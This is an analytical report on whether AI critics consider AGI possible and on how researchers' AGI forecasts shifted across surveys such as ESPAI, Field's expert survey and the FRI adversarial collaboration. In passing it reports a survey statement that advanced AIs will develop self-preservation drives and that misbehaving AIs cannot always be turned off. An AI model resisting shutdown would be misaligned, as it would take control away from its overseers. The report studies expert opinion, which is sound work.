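Bender sometimes says more specifically what she is criticizing. In the podcast episode about *AI 2027*, she and Hanna had already described AGI as "not inevitable nor possibly even real". Bender (2026) gives more of the reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry dated January 2026 and published by Oxford University Press in June. She cites the 1955 proposal for the summer project that gave AI its name. The proposers conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Bender calls this the "unfounded assumption that 'learning' and 'intelligence' are computable".

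She argues partly from history, pointing out that people in earlier centuries compared the nervous system with hydraulic machinery, a piano and telephone wiring, choosing whatever technology was impressive at the time. She thinks the comparison with a computer feels like plain fact now because of the period we live in. She also draws on work by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues, who criticise "makeism", the belief that we can recreate cognition computationally and that doing so would explain it. They still want scientists to use computer models to study the mind, as long as nobody confuses the two.

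This directly challenges Häggström's argument for feasibility, which relies on the view that intelligence is fundamentally information processing. The two sides disagree about whether AGI is possible, not just about when it will come or what to call it.

The history of metaphors weakens Häggström's position less than it may seem to. It shows that the popularity of the computer comparison is poor evidence for it, but that comparison could still be right even though the piano comparison failed. AGI in the usual sense also needs only to match what people can do, and it could do so without working like a brain, just as chess programs beat grandmasters without thinking as they do. To show that AGI is impossible, Bender would have to explain why no computation could match human abilities, and calling the opposite assumption unfounded doesn't explain that.

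Bender appears to doubt that AGI is feasible, and she puts the burden of proof on those who say it is. She calls their assumption unfounded, but she may not have intended to rule AGI out, since an unfounded assumption can turn out to be true.

The entry also restates her view of language models, well after reasoning models arrived. In a footnote, she hypothesizes that such systems only model how word forms are distributed in text, and that their testers misread the output as reasoning. The research she cites on that point dates from 2021 to 2023, before o1-preview, so it can't show how well the hypothesis fits reasoning models. She may have other reasons for applying it to them.

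### Narayanan and Kapoor after o3

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, responded much more directly to OpenAI's release of o3 in April 2025. This reasoning model had also learned to search the web and use other tools, and some commentators called it AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published on 1 May, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) asked readers to imagine a future system with the same architecture but much greater competence. It would always find the right webpage and write or download any code it needed. If asked to play chess, it would fetch a chess engine and beat everyone.

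Two of the best-known critics of AI hype ask, "Would our hypothetical system be AGI?" and answer, "Arguably, yes." They say that building it would take engineering and further training but no scientific breakthrough, so they accept that something close to an existing system could meet some definitions of AGI. They add that its architecture would seriously limit it. For instance, it couldn't learn new skills from experience without another round of training, and it would probably fail badly at many real-world tasks.

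They object that meeting such a definition would change very little. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone because an explosion is unmistakable and its effects are immediate. When an AI system crosses some threshold of ability, the moment is not obvious and the effects are not immediate. Companies still have to build products on it, retrain staff and reorganise their work, which took decades with electricity and computing. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard, where both hold affiliations, summarised their position as a warning that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold.

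They also give a more detailed argument about definitions than most critics. Some definitions depend on a system's effects on the world, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. A laboratory can't test for that, because the result depends on what society allows. However clever an AI system is, it can't outperform a medical researcher if nobody lets it run large experiments on people. Other definitions depend on what happens inside the system, such as whether it really understands cause and effect, which researchers can't reliably observe. The most common kind uses benchmark scores, which developers can raise without making a system useful.

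The argument shows that no simple test will identify a system as AGI on the day of its release, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can only judge this in retrospect. But if historians in 2100 could say whether AGI existed by 2060, a forecast about 2060 can be true or false today, even though nobody can score it quickly.

In September 2025 the pair renamed their newsletter from *AI Snake Oil* to *AI as Normal Technology*, after an essay they had published that April. They described this as a shift away from writing about AI's present and near-term effects. Their central claim was still that AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and they explained in part of a guide why it was hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*.

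### Common ground with *AI 2027*

Two months later they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) with three of the writers of *AI 2027*: Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. It grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where some of them spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft of the paper, which sets out eleven points of agreement.

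They began by fixing a definition. "Strong AGI" in their text means AI systems that learn, adapt, generalise, act autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and cheaper. This is far more demanding than the definitions that a better o3 might meet. With the term settled, both sides agreed on the following:

- AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists.
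- Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
- AI systems could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- It would not be very surprising if, at the end of 2029, AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website.

Both sides also think that alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems, and that developers should be more open about safety.

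Their timelines differ much more than the list suggests. Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, each two to four years later than it had been when they published *AI 2027* in April. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date, but didn't expect it "anytime soon". They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. That would put the full automation of labour later than 2075, which is well within the range of forecasts by AI researchers in general, whose combined forecast for that milestone in the 2023 ESPAI survey was 2116.

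They also disagree about how strong AGI could come about. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone will develop it in a laboratory, for example by scaling up language models. They regard it as a joint property of a system and its environment, so they think building it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research.

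There is little disagreement about whether AGI is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a gradual route to strong AGI, with an endpoint too far off for people to reasonably foresee and plan for. They expect that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, much as machines came to do far more physical work than people after the industrial revolution. This prediction falls somewhat short of strong AGI, since machines can do most of the world's lifting without matching a human body at everything, but it would be a strange one for someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy.

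Some of the agreement was easy to reach because "possible by 2027 or 2028" and "wouldn't be that surprised" are weak commitments. Narayanan and Kapoor also can't speak for Bender, who took no part and questions whether intelligence is computable. The exercise does show that critics of the word "AGI" can argue productively about the underlying idea once someone defines it. That counts against the claim that AGI forecasts are always meaningless and supports the weaker claim that they are meaningless until the forecaster defines the term.

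Narayanan and Kapoor have also said what would count against their view. The joint text quotes them as admitting that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which they build ever better versions of themselves. In a forum thread, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a commenter reports that Narayanan apparently said in an interview that he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. That is a paraphrase, and "fairly general-purpose" is vague enough that people could disagree about whether this has happened.

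### What the statements assert

The table sorts ten statements by their deciding words. A statement can fall under more than one heading.

| Speaker and date | Deciding words | What they assert |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, September 2024 | "a way of not being clear" | The term ("general purpose") is too vague |
| Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, February 2025 | cannot "draw definitive conclusions" | The term is too vague; no view on feasibility |
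| Salvaggio, interviewed by Hendrix, March 2025 | "not a technology at the moment" | AGI doesn't exist yet; no view on feasibility |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, May 2025 | "Arguably, yes" | Near, by some definitions; the term marks no useful threshold |
| Hanna and Bender, June 2025 | "lacks a precise meaning" | The term is too vague; AGI is not imminent; no view on feasibility |
| Mitchell, quoted by Slashdot, June 2025 | "as for now" | Current claims are empty; no view on feasibility |
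| AI Now Institute, 2025 | large models can "never be intelligent" as humans are | Current methods will not reach AGI |
| Bender and Hanna's podcast on *AI 2027*, 2025 | "nor possibly even real" | Doubt that AGI is possible |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, in Kapoor and colleagues, November 2025 | not "anytime soon" | Strong AGI is distant; scaling language models will not reach it |
| Bender, January 2026 | "unfounded assumption" | Doubt that AGI is possible |

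None of the ten statements is an outright claim that AGI is impossible. Two express doubt that it can be built, and both involve Bender. The most common complaint is about the term "AGI".

The later statements mostly restate earlier views. Mitchell made much the same criticism in June 2025 as in September 2024, and Bender's position in 2026 is familiar. Narayanan and Kapoor engaged most closely with the new models. They conceded that a system might soon qualify as AGI but denied that the label matters. Borhane Blili-Hamelin did report a change of mind on Hendrix's podcast. Blili-Hamelin had come to the subject knowing little about it and was surprised to find many accounts of AGI "incredibly thoughtful", but the change did not concern whether AGI is feasible.

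### Prominent voices and silent ones

The table covers 20 named people and one institute, counting all sixteen authors of the north-star paper. They are a tiny, non-random sample of the field. If even one other well-known critic, such as Meredith Whittaker, Deborah Raji or Abeba Birhane, flatly denied that AGI is possible, the balance of views in the table would change noticeably.

The 20 aren't independent of one another either. Mitchell and Salvaggio appear individually and again through the north-star paper, which they helped write. Bender, Mitchell and Gebru wrote an influential critique of language models together. AI Now's writers cite Bender, the north-star paper, and Narayanan and Kapoor. People who read one another's work and write together tend to arrive at similar objections, which may partly explain why "the term is too vague" comes up so often.

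Journalists and podcast hosts also favour people who have something striking to say about AGI, and editors put the most striking part in the headline. A researcher who thinks AGI is possible, probably decades away and irrelevant to her own work is unlikely to be invited. Mitchell told Hendrix that she doesn't represent everyone even at Hugging Face, and Hendrix noted that his three guests didn't necessarily speak for all their co-authors.

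Researchers who have said nothing about AGI may work on something else. Mitchell used to work for an assistive technology company, where the goal was to help people and AGI wasn't relevant. Blili-Hamelin paid little attention to AGI until the computer scientist Talia Ringer proposed a joint critique in the spring of 2023. In 2022, anyone who took Blili-Hamelin's silence as denial that AGI is possible would have been guessing.

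Some researchers may also keep quiet about AGI deliberately. AI Now's writers argue that warnings about existential risk make AI look more powerful than it is and so help the companies that sell it. A researcher who agrees has a reason to avoid discussing AGI whether she is sure it will be built or thinks it can't be, so her silence isn't evidence of either view.

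## How far apart are the groups when asked the same question?

A limited search found no study in which AI-ethics and AI-safety researchers answered the same question about AGI. Three small studies come closest. In each, people from groups that tend to disagree about AI answered the same questions. The results suggest that such groups differ a great deal over how dangerous AGI would be, moderately over whether current methods will reach it, and hardly at all over whether anyone can build it.

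### Nine statements about AI

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He asked them to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined AGI as AI better at STEM research than the best human scientists. The table gives the average ratings for six of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Gap between safety researchers and academics, in standard deviations |
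|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 1.0 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.0 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.4 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.2 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 0.3 |
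| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 0.1 |

The last column divides each gap by the standard deviation of everyone's answers, which measures how widely individuals differ. For the statement about existing paradigms, the result is (3.57 − 2.40) / 1.18, or about 1. A gap of one standard deviation is large for a question of opinion, but the two groups' answers still overlap a lot. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen safety researcher would be more optimistic about existing methods than a randomly chosen academic about 76% of the time.

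A rating of 3 is neutral, so on average the safety researchers leaned towards agreeing with that statement and the academics leaned towards disagreeing, neither strongly. Only 27% of the whole sample agreed with it. This fits the AAAI survey, where 76% doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI, although someone could share that doubt and still think that existing paradigms will get there with clever changes.

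The statement that AGI is too far away to worry about is harder to interpret, because it combines a date with a judgement about what deserves worry. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 but thinks humanity needs decades to prepare would disagree with it, while someone who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks it will be harmless might agree. Respondents as a whole were also split. 42% agreed, and the ratings varied almost as much as if equal numbers had chosen each of the five options, so the academics' average of 3.18 may reflect disagreement among them rather than indifference.

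None of the nine statements was about whether AGI is feasible. The closest evidence is a selection of ten written answers about the top misconception people have about catastrophic risk. Two respondents rejected current methods, and one of them thought it would never be possible "for neural techniques (including LLMs) to produce AGI". That rules out a very broad family of methods, but not AGI itself. Two other answers, one about corporations using AI unethically and one about slow structural harms such as inequality, sound much more like AI ethics. Neither respondent mentioned whether AGI is possible.

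Readers could also misunderstand the paper's phrase "AGI timelines". Field asked when people thought "we should build AGI", and he calls their answers desired timelines. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to prefer shorter timelines, meaning that they wanted AGI sooner, not that they expected it sooner. The four options ranged from never building AGI to developing more powerful systems as fast as possible, so respondents who thought AGI was impossible had no way to say so.

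### Seven safety researchers

The safety group appears to have had only seven people. Field reports that 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers, which would be about ten people out of 111. But the group's average ratings for all nine statements are whole numbers of sevenths, as they would be if seven people each gave a whole number. For example, 3.57 is 25/7 and 1.86 is 13/7, rounded to two decimal places.

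That is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because only seven of the hundred possible two-decimal endings correspond to sevenths. A group of 14 could also produce these averages, but only if all nine totals were even, which has a chance of about 1 in 500. The same reasoning suggests that the industry group had 14 people and the academic group about 55. Field's percentages for the groups also fit a total of 86 people better than 111, perhaps because only 87 respondents reached the final third of the survey.

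With groups of 7 and 55, the standard error of the gap is

s × √(1/7 + 1/55) ≈ 0.40s

where s is the standard deviation of the answers. Doubling this gives a rough 95% margin of error of 0.8 standard deviations. On both of the AGI statements, the true gap could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8 standard deviations. The groups probably do differ, but the difference might be slight or enormous.

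A single respondent could change these results a lot. If one safety researcher had strongly disagreed, rather than strongly agreed, that existing paradigms can produce AGI, the group's average would have dropped from 3.57 to 3, and the gap with the academics would have halved.

The margin of error also assumes that the seven were a random sample of safety researchers, which they weren't. Most came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, where Field was a fellow when he ran the survey. People in the same programme may well agree with one another more than with the rest of the field.

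Even so, the total of 25 points is a small clue to how safety researchers see current methods. Seven people can only reach that total if between two and six of them agreed with the method claim, so at least one did not. Steven Byrnes guessed that more than 95% of people in alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. One person who did not agree is weak evidence against his guess, because even if he is right, a random group of seven would include at least one person who does not think this about 30% of the time.

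The academics whom this survey compares with safety researchers work on machine learning, though a few may also work on ethics. This is a bigger obstacle to using the survey to compare ethics with safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those he emailed had written machine-learning papers for the NeurIPS conference, and about 100 were PhD students researching machine learning. Participants needed graduate coursework in machine learning or at least a year of professional experience with it, which would exclude most of the lawyers, philosophers and sociologists who publish at FAccT.

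Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. If so, the academics in his sample were probably more sympathetic to safety researchers' views than academics in general, and the true gap between the groups would be wider.

### Can people disagree about danger but agree about AGI?

The groups in Field's survey differed most about danger, not about AGI. The survey included only seven safety researchers, so this could easily be due to chance. But the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found the same pattern in a much more thorough study of people who disagreed about AI risk.

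In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. The concerned participants were AI-safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events, and two were experts in relevant fields. In an earlier FRI tournament, all the sceptics had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%.

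For eight weeks the participants read background material, debated on an online forum and talked in video calls, most of which had a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups' forecasts barely converged. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. An existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse so severe that humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

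Yet both groups thought "powerful AI" was very likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

By a rough calculation, little of the disagreement about danger came from doubts that powerful AI will be built. If a catastrophe would require powerful AI, dividing each group's probability of catastrophe by its probability of powerful AI gives the risk it sees once such AI exists. That risk is about 23% for the concerned group (20 / 0.88) and 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12 / 0.90). The concerned group's figure is about 170 times the sceptics', almost the same as the ratio between their original estimates of catastrophe.

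FRI chose the sceptics for their low estimates of extinction risk. If people were usually unworried because they thought powerful AI was unlikely, the group would probably have included several who thought so. But FRI also looked for people who had explained their forecasts well and would collaborate. People who thought AGI was unrealistic might not have volunteered to spend 80 hours discussing its effects.

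The preparation could have influenced the sceptics too. Before the discussions, FRI asked them to read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material about existential risk from AI. Their estimates of catastrophe hardly moved during the project, so they were not easily persuaded, but the reading might still have changed their views about what AI will be able to do.

### Four centuries apart

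People who agree about 2100 can still differ widely over what happens before and after it. Someone who expects powerful AI around 2035 and someone who expects it around 2080 could both give it about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Many sceptics argued that AI would take longer than the concerned group thought, either because it needed fundamental breakthroughs or because technology usually takes longer than its developers plan.

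Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would replace people as the main influence on the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". But the median sceptic was still 90% confident that AI would be better than people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by the end of this century.

The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. Important tasks might still need people even if AI could do more than 95% of cognitive work. AI might also take longer to master physical skills, which would matter for gaining control of resources. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would be developed by 2100 but not widely deployed, for instance because it cost too much or people decided against it, compared with a median of 4% in the concerned group. These reasons only partly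 explain a delay of some 350 years, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, a summary posted to an effective-altruism forum in March 2024, lists the delay among the questions for further research.

The groups were divided even more clearly on economic growth. When participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, the concerned group's answers ranged from 15% to 75% and the sceptics' from 0.1% to 11.2%. This resembles Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's disagreement with *AI 2027*, which is also more about how quickly AI will change the world than about what machines can eventually do.

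These sceptics weren't AI-ethics researchers, and 22 people chosen because they disagreed can't represent any profession. But the study shows that informed people can think AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and still be confident that something close to AGI is coming. An ethics researcher who dismisses warnings about extinction may believe both things too, so her dismissal is poor evidence that she thinks AGI is impossible.

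### Laboratories and universities

In a more recent study, researchers' views differed mainly by employer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, defined as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

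The interviewers asked whether AI would eventually do AI research itself, and whether this would lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster until the process no longer needs people. Most researchers at frontier companies thought steady improvements would be enough to automate AI research. Academics more often saw fundamental obstacles that would require new ideas.

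There were exceptions. One professor expected AI to search through the many design choices in training a model, and didn't see "any obstacle" to automating the work of a PhD student. A PhD student disagreed, doubting that current language models could come up with ideas that change a whole field. The student argued that it is hard to train a model to do this because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will be that important.

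Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. This is indirect evidence about belief in AGI, since someone who thought machines could never match human researchers would find that idea hard to accept. Field and colleagues found doubts about explosive growth in 16 of the interviews, largely over limits such as computing power and data. A person can have these doubts and still expect AI to match human researchers eventually.

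The interviewees also described pressures on what people at universities and companies are willing to say. One academic said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor called scepticism a cultural habit in academia, where people who don't criticise seem to know too little. Company leaders, by contrast, encouraged discussion of these scenarios. If academics hide some of their expectations and company researchers exaggerate theirs, the two groups' private views may be closer than they sound.

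The divide may also exist because company researchers have seen rapid progress first-hand and because "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies. Some of the more sceptical interviewees pointed out that the companies depend on investors and have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. The interviews don't show how much each factor matters. Part of the difference probably existed before the researchers joined the companies, as with people who choose to work in AI safety.

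Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to an interview, and the sample was not random. The researchers found some participants through papers about self-improving AI and related conference workshops, and others through recommendations and contacts from an AI-safety training programme. The academics had therefore thought about the subject more than most of their colleagues. A language model, Claude, sorted participants' views of how clear the path was, and only one researcher developed the categories for the interview themes.

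Field's earlier survey doesn't show the same division. Its industry respondents were less confident than its academics that existing paradigms can produce AGI (2.29 against 2.40), but with only 14 people in the industry group, that difference is far too small to mean anything. That group included engineers and researchers at any company, not just the few that build the most advanced models. Working in industry may matter much less than working at one of those companies.

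Where researchers work could explain part of the apparent difference between ethics and safety. If ethics researchers are more likely to work at universities and safety researchers at frontier companies, a survey would show a difference between the two fields even if colleagues at the same institution agreed. Neither the survey nor the interviews compared ethics and safety researchers within universities and within companies, which would be needed to separate the effects.

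### Why subtracting dates misleads

The safety leaders at the Summit on Existential Security gave a median date of 2033 for AGI. In the 2024 round of ESPAI, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. These dates are nine years apart, but they are for different milestones, so the gap doesn't reliably show how much earlier safety researchers expect AGI than AI researchers in general.

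But in that same round, the authors' dates for HLMI and for the full automation of labour (FAOL) differed by 56 years, compared with the 69 years that Grace and colleagues found in 2023. The wording of a question can move a group's date by more than half a century, so a nine-year difference between two groups who answered different questions may not reflect any difference in their beliefs.

The nine-year gap also depends on which ESPAI question is used for the comparison. The Summit survey defined AGI in terms of automating jobs, which FAOL also covers. Compared with the FAOL date, the safety leaders' forecast would be about 65 years earlier than the AI authors'.

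Asking for a year instead of a probability also affects the forecast. The Summit organisers asked only for years. In ESPAI's 2023 round, answers to that form of the question put HLMI 17 years away, compared with 24 years in the combined result. If the 2024 date moved earlier by the same seven years, AI authors would expect HLMI in about 2035, two years after the Summit's median.

| AI authors' date to compare with the Summit's 2033 | Year | Apparent gap |
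|---|---|---|
| HLMI, assuming the 2023 effect of asking only for years | About 2035 | 2 years |
| HLMI, as the 2024 survey reported it | 2042 | 9 years |
| FAOL, from the 56-year gap in 2024 | About 2098 | 65 years |

None of these is the true gap. The surveys also took place at different times, and the Summit figure is the median of individual answers, whereas ESPAI's comes from an averaged probability curve. These differences could move the dates closer together or further apart, and nobody has asked both groups the same question to find out which.

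People can easily mix up dates even within a single survey series. In his introduction, Field gives 2061 as the median expert's answer to AI Impacts' question about when AI will exceed human performance, but the paper he cites, on the 2023 round, puts HLMI at 2047. His figure probably comes from an earlier round. It is 28 years later than the Summit's 2033, twice the gap between 2033 and 2047.

Field's own survey avoids this problem because all his respondents rated the same statements. Its weakness is its small sample, which is easier to fix than mismatched questions. If 30% of ethics researchers and 10% of safety researchers think AGI is impossible, a survey that put that question to random samples of about 60 people from each field would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

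## How did beliefs change with reasoning models and agents?

AI researchers expect human-level AI sooner than they did in 2022, but most of the change that surveys have measured came before reasoning models existed. OpenAI released the reasoning models o1-preview in September 2024 and o3 in April 2025, and over the next year developers released more capable agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). Several of the most quoted surveys closed before most of these releases.

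### What respondents could have seen

The table lists the main surveys alongside those releases. It includes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same experts repeatedly since summer 2025.

| When people answered | Survey | Position relative to the new models |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June–3 August 2022 | ESPAI | Before ChatGPT |
| 5–24 October 2023 | ESPAI | After ChatGPT, before reasoning models |
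| 20 June–22 July 2024 | O'Donovan and colleagues | About two months before o1-preview |
| Between summer 2024 and early March 2025 | AAAI | Before or after o1-preview, but before o3 |
| December 2024 | ESPAI | Three months after o1-preview |
| Summer 2025 | LEAP, wave 1 | After o3 |
| 20 April–11 May 2026 | LEAP, wave 8 | After a further year of work on agents |

The 51% who told O'Donovan and colleagues that AGI is inevitable had therefore never used a publicly released reasoning model.

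The AAAI survey, in which 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI, is harder to date. AAAI (2025) says that its panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and met in person in January, but it doesn't give a date for the questionnaire. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) announced the finished document on 7 March. Respondents therefore answered at some point within about nine months, and o1-preview came out roughly a third of the way through that period. Some or all of them may have answered before they could try a reasoning model, so the 76% figure can't be treated as a judgment about such models.

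Publication delays make old opinions look current. Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2023 wave of ESPAI appeared in a journal in October 2025, so citing it as "2025" makes the forecast look two years newer than it is. In their April 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues still called the 2023 wave the most recent large expert survey and quoted its date of 2047. Researchers had answered the next wave 16 months earlier, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026. By then the answers, given before the release of o3, were 21 months old.

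The surveys are still good evidence of what researchers believed when they answered, and a survey that closed before o1-preview was released provides a baseline for measuring how beliefs changed. But a claim such as "most AI researchers doubt that current methods will reach AGI" needs a date, because "current methods" meant something different in 2024 than it does in late 2026.

### Eight years of ESPAI

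ESPAI has the longest record of researchers' forecasts, and AI Impacts has kept the questions almost the same throughout. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2022 wave also drew respondents from the same two conferences as the 2016 wave, NeurIPS and ICML. The table shows the date by which respondents in each wave gave a 50% chance of HLMI (every task) and of FAOL (every occupation).

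| Wave | HLMI | Years away | FAOL | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 or 2059 | 37 or 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

The last row comes from the survey wave that AI Impacts ran in December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", and the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported the dates. For 2022, Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI, while Grace and colleagues give 2060. The difference is probably due to rounding, because Grace and colleagues also put the 2022 wait at 37 years, which gives 2059 if counted from summer 2022.

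The wait gets shorter even when nobody changes their mind. Someone who firmly expects HLMI in 2047 will say that it is 24 years away in 2023 and 23 years away in 2024. If T is the forecast date and t is the date of the survey, the wait is T − t, so

change in wait = change in forecast date − time elapsed

Between the last two waves, the forecast wait fell from 24 years to 18. The forecast date moved five years earlier, and the other year had passed between the waves. Portfolio correctly describes the wait as shrinking from 45 years to 18 over the whole series, but eight years of that 27-year drop are the time between 2016 and 2024, and the forecast date itself moved 19 years earlier.

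Of those 19 years, 12 or 13 came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Expectations had hardly moved in the previous six years, and they moved by another five years after 2023. The biggest shift therefore happened nearly a year before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1-preview.

### What happened between 2022 and 2023?

Grace and colleagues describe an eventful period between the two waves, in which OpenAI launched ChatGPT, thousands of people signed two public letters about AI safety, and governments began to discuss regulation. Researchers might have predicted an earlier date for AGI because they had tried ChatGPT or because people around them had started to talk about AGI, and the survey can't separate these reasons.

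The change doesn't seem to come from the sample, since respondents from the venues that AI Impacts added in 2023 gave similar answers to the rest. The wording of the question can't explain it either. In 2023, even respondents who were asked the form that produces later dates gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years, compared with 37 years for both forms combined in 2022.

Other forecasts moved by far fewer years. The date by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027, but this cut the wait from seven years to four, a proportional change at least as large as the one in the headline date. Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower tasks in both years. Forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average change was one year. Researchers in 2023 already expected most of these tasks to be feasible within a decade, which left less room for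 a large change.

Researchers brought forward their dates for HLMI without greatly changing their other beliefs about AI. Their views on what would follow HLMI barely changed. One question described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development and makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In both waves, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly right. The share who said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there rose only slightly, from 56% in 2022 to 60% in 2023, and had been 67% in 2016.

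The FAOL forecasts are a reason to treat small changes in forecast dates with caution. Between 2016 and 2022, the FAOL date moved 28 years later, while the HLMI date moved a year or two earlier. It would be odd for researchers to expect machines to do every task slightly sooner but every job much later. Both dates have moved in the same direction since 2022.

### How solid is the move to 2042?

The five-year change between 2023 and 2024 is smaller, and the two samples differ in more ways. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses in 2024 and received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, compared with 15% the year before. After removing people invited by mistake, AI Impacts had 1,580 respondents.

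The organisers think the sample probably contains too few researchers from the companies that build the most advanced models, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to choose whom to invite. If researchers at these companies expect HLMI sooner than academics do, as the interviews by Field and colleagues might suggest, and the survey misses more of them each year, ESPAI will understate how quickly the field's forecasts are moving earlier.

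Other changes in the sample could instead move the date earlier. In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If their share of the sample rose by ten percentage points, the group's date would move about one year earlier even if nobody changed their mind. A five-year change would require a much larger shift in the sample, so the sample is unlikely to explain all of it.

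Some of ESPAI's known faults affect its dates more than its trend. If asking about tasks instead of occupations makes every answer too early by the same amount, the error cancels out when you compare the four waves. You can therefore doubt the 2042 forecast and still accept that researchers expected HLMI earlier in 2024 than in 2023.

### Asking the same people again

AI Impacts invites a new set of authors for each wave of its survey. Results can therefore differ between waves because people changed their minds, or because different people published at the chosen conferences or replied. A panel avoids most of this problem because its organisers compare each person's new answer with their earlier one.

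A panel also measures change more precisely. Suppose that n people answer in each wave, that s is the standard deviation of their answers, and that r is the correlation between one person's answers in the two waves. The standard error of the average change is

- s√(2/n) for two fresh samples
- s√(2(1 − r)/n) for a panel

If r is 0.8, the panel's error is less than half that of two separate samples of the same size. A panel of 264 people would then measure a change as precisely as two separate samples of 1,320 each. The panel is more precise because stable differences between people cancel out. A lifelong sceptic who gives the same low answer both times adds nothing to the measured change, but if she replied in only one of two separate samples, her answer would shift the result.

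Panels have drawbacks too. Some members drop out, and those who stay may be more interested in the subject than their colleagues. They also get practice at answering the questions. And unlike a fresh sample, a panel can't show how a field changes when new people join it.

LEAP is the main panel of this kind. Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first repeat of a question from the opening wave, nine months after panelists first answered it. Panelists forecast how much AI will affect society by 2040, using a scale that Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

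| Group | Average in summer 2025 | Average in spring 2026 | Change |
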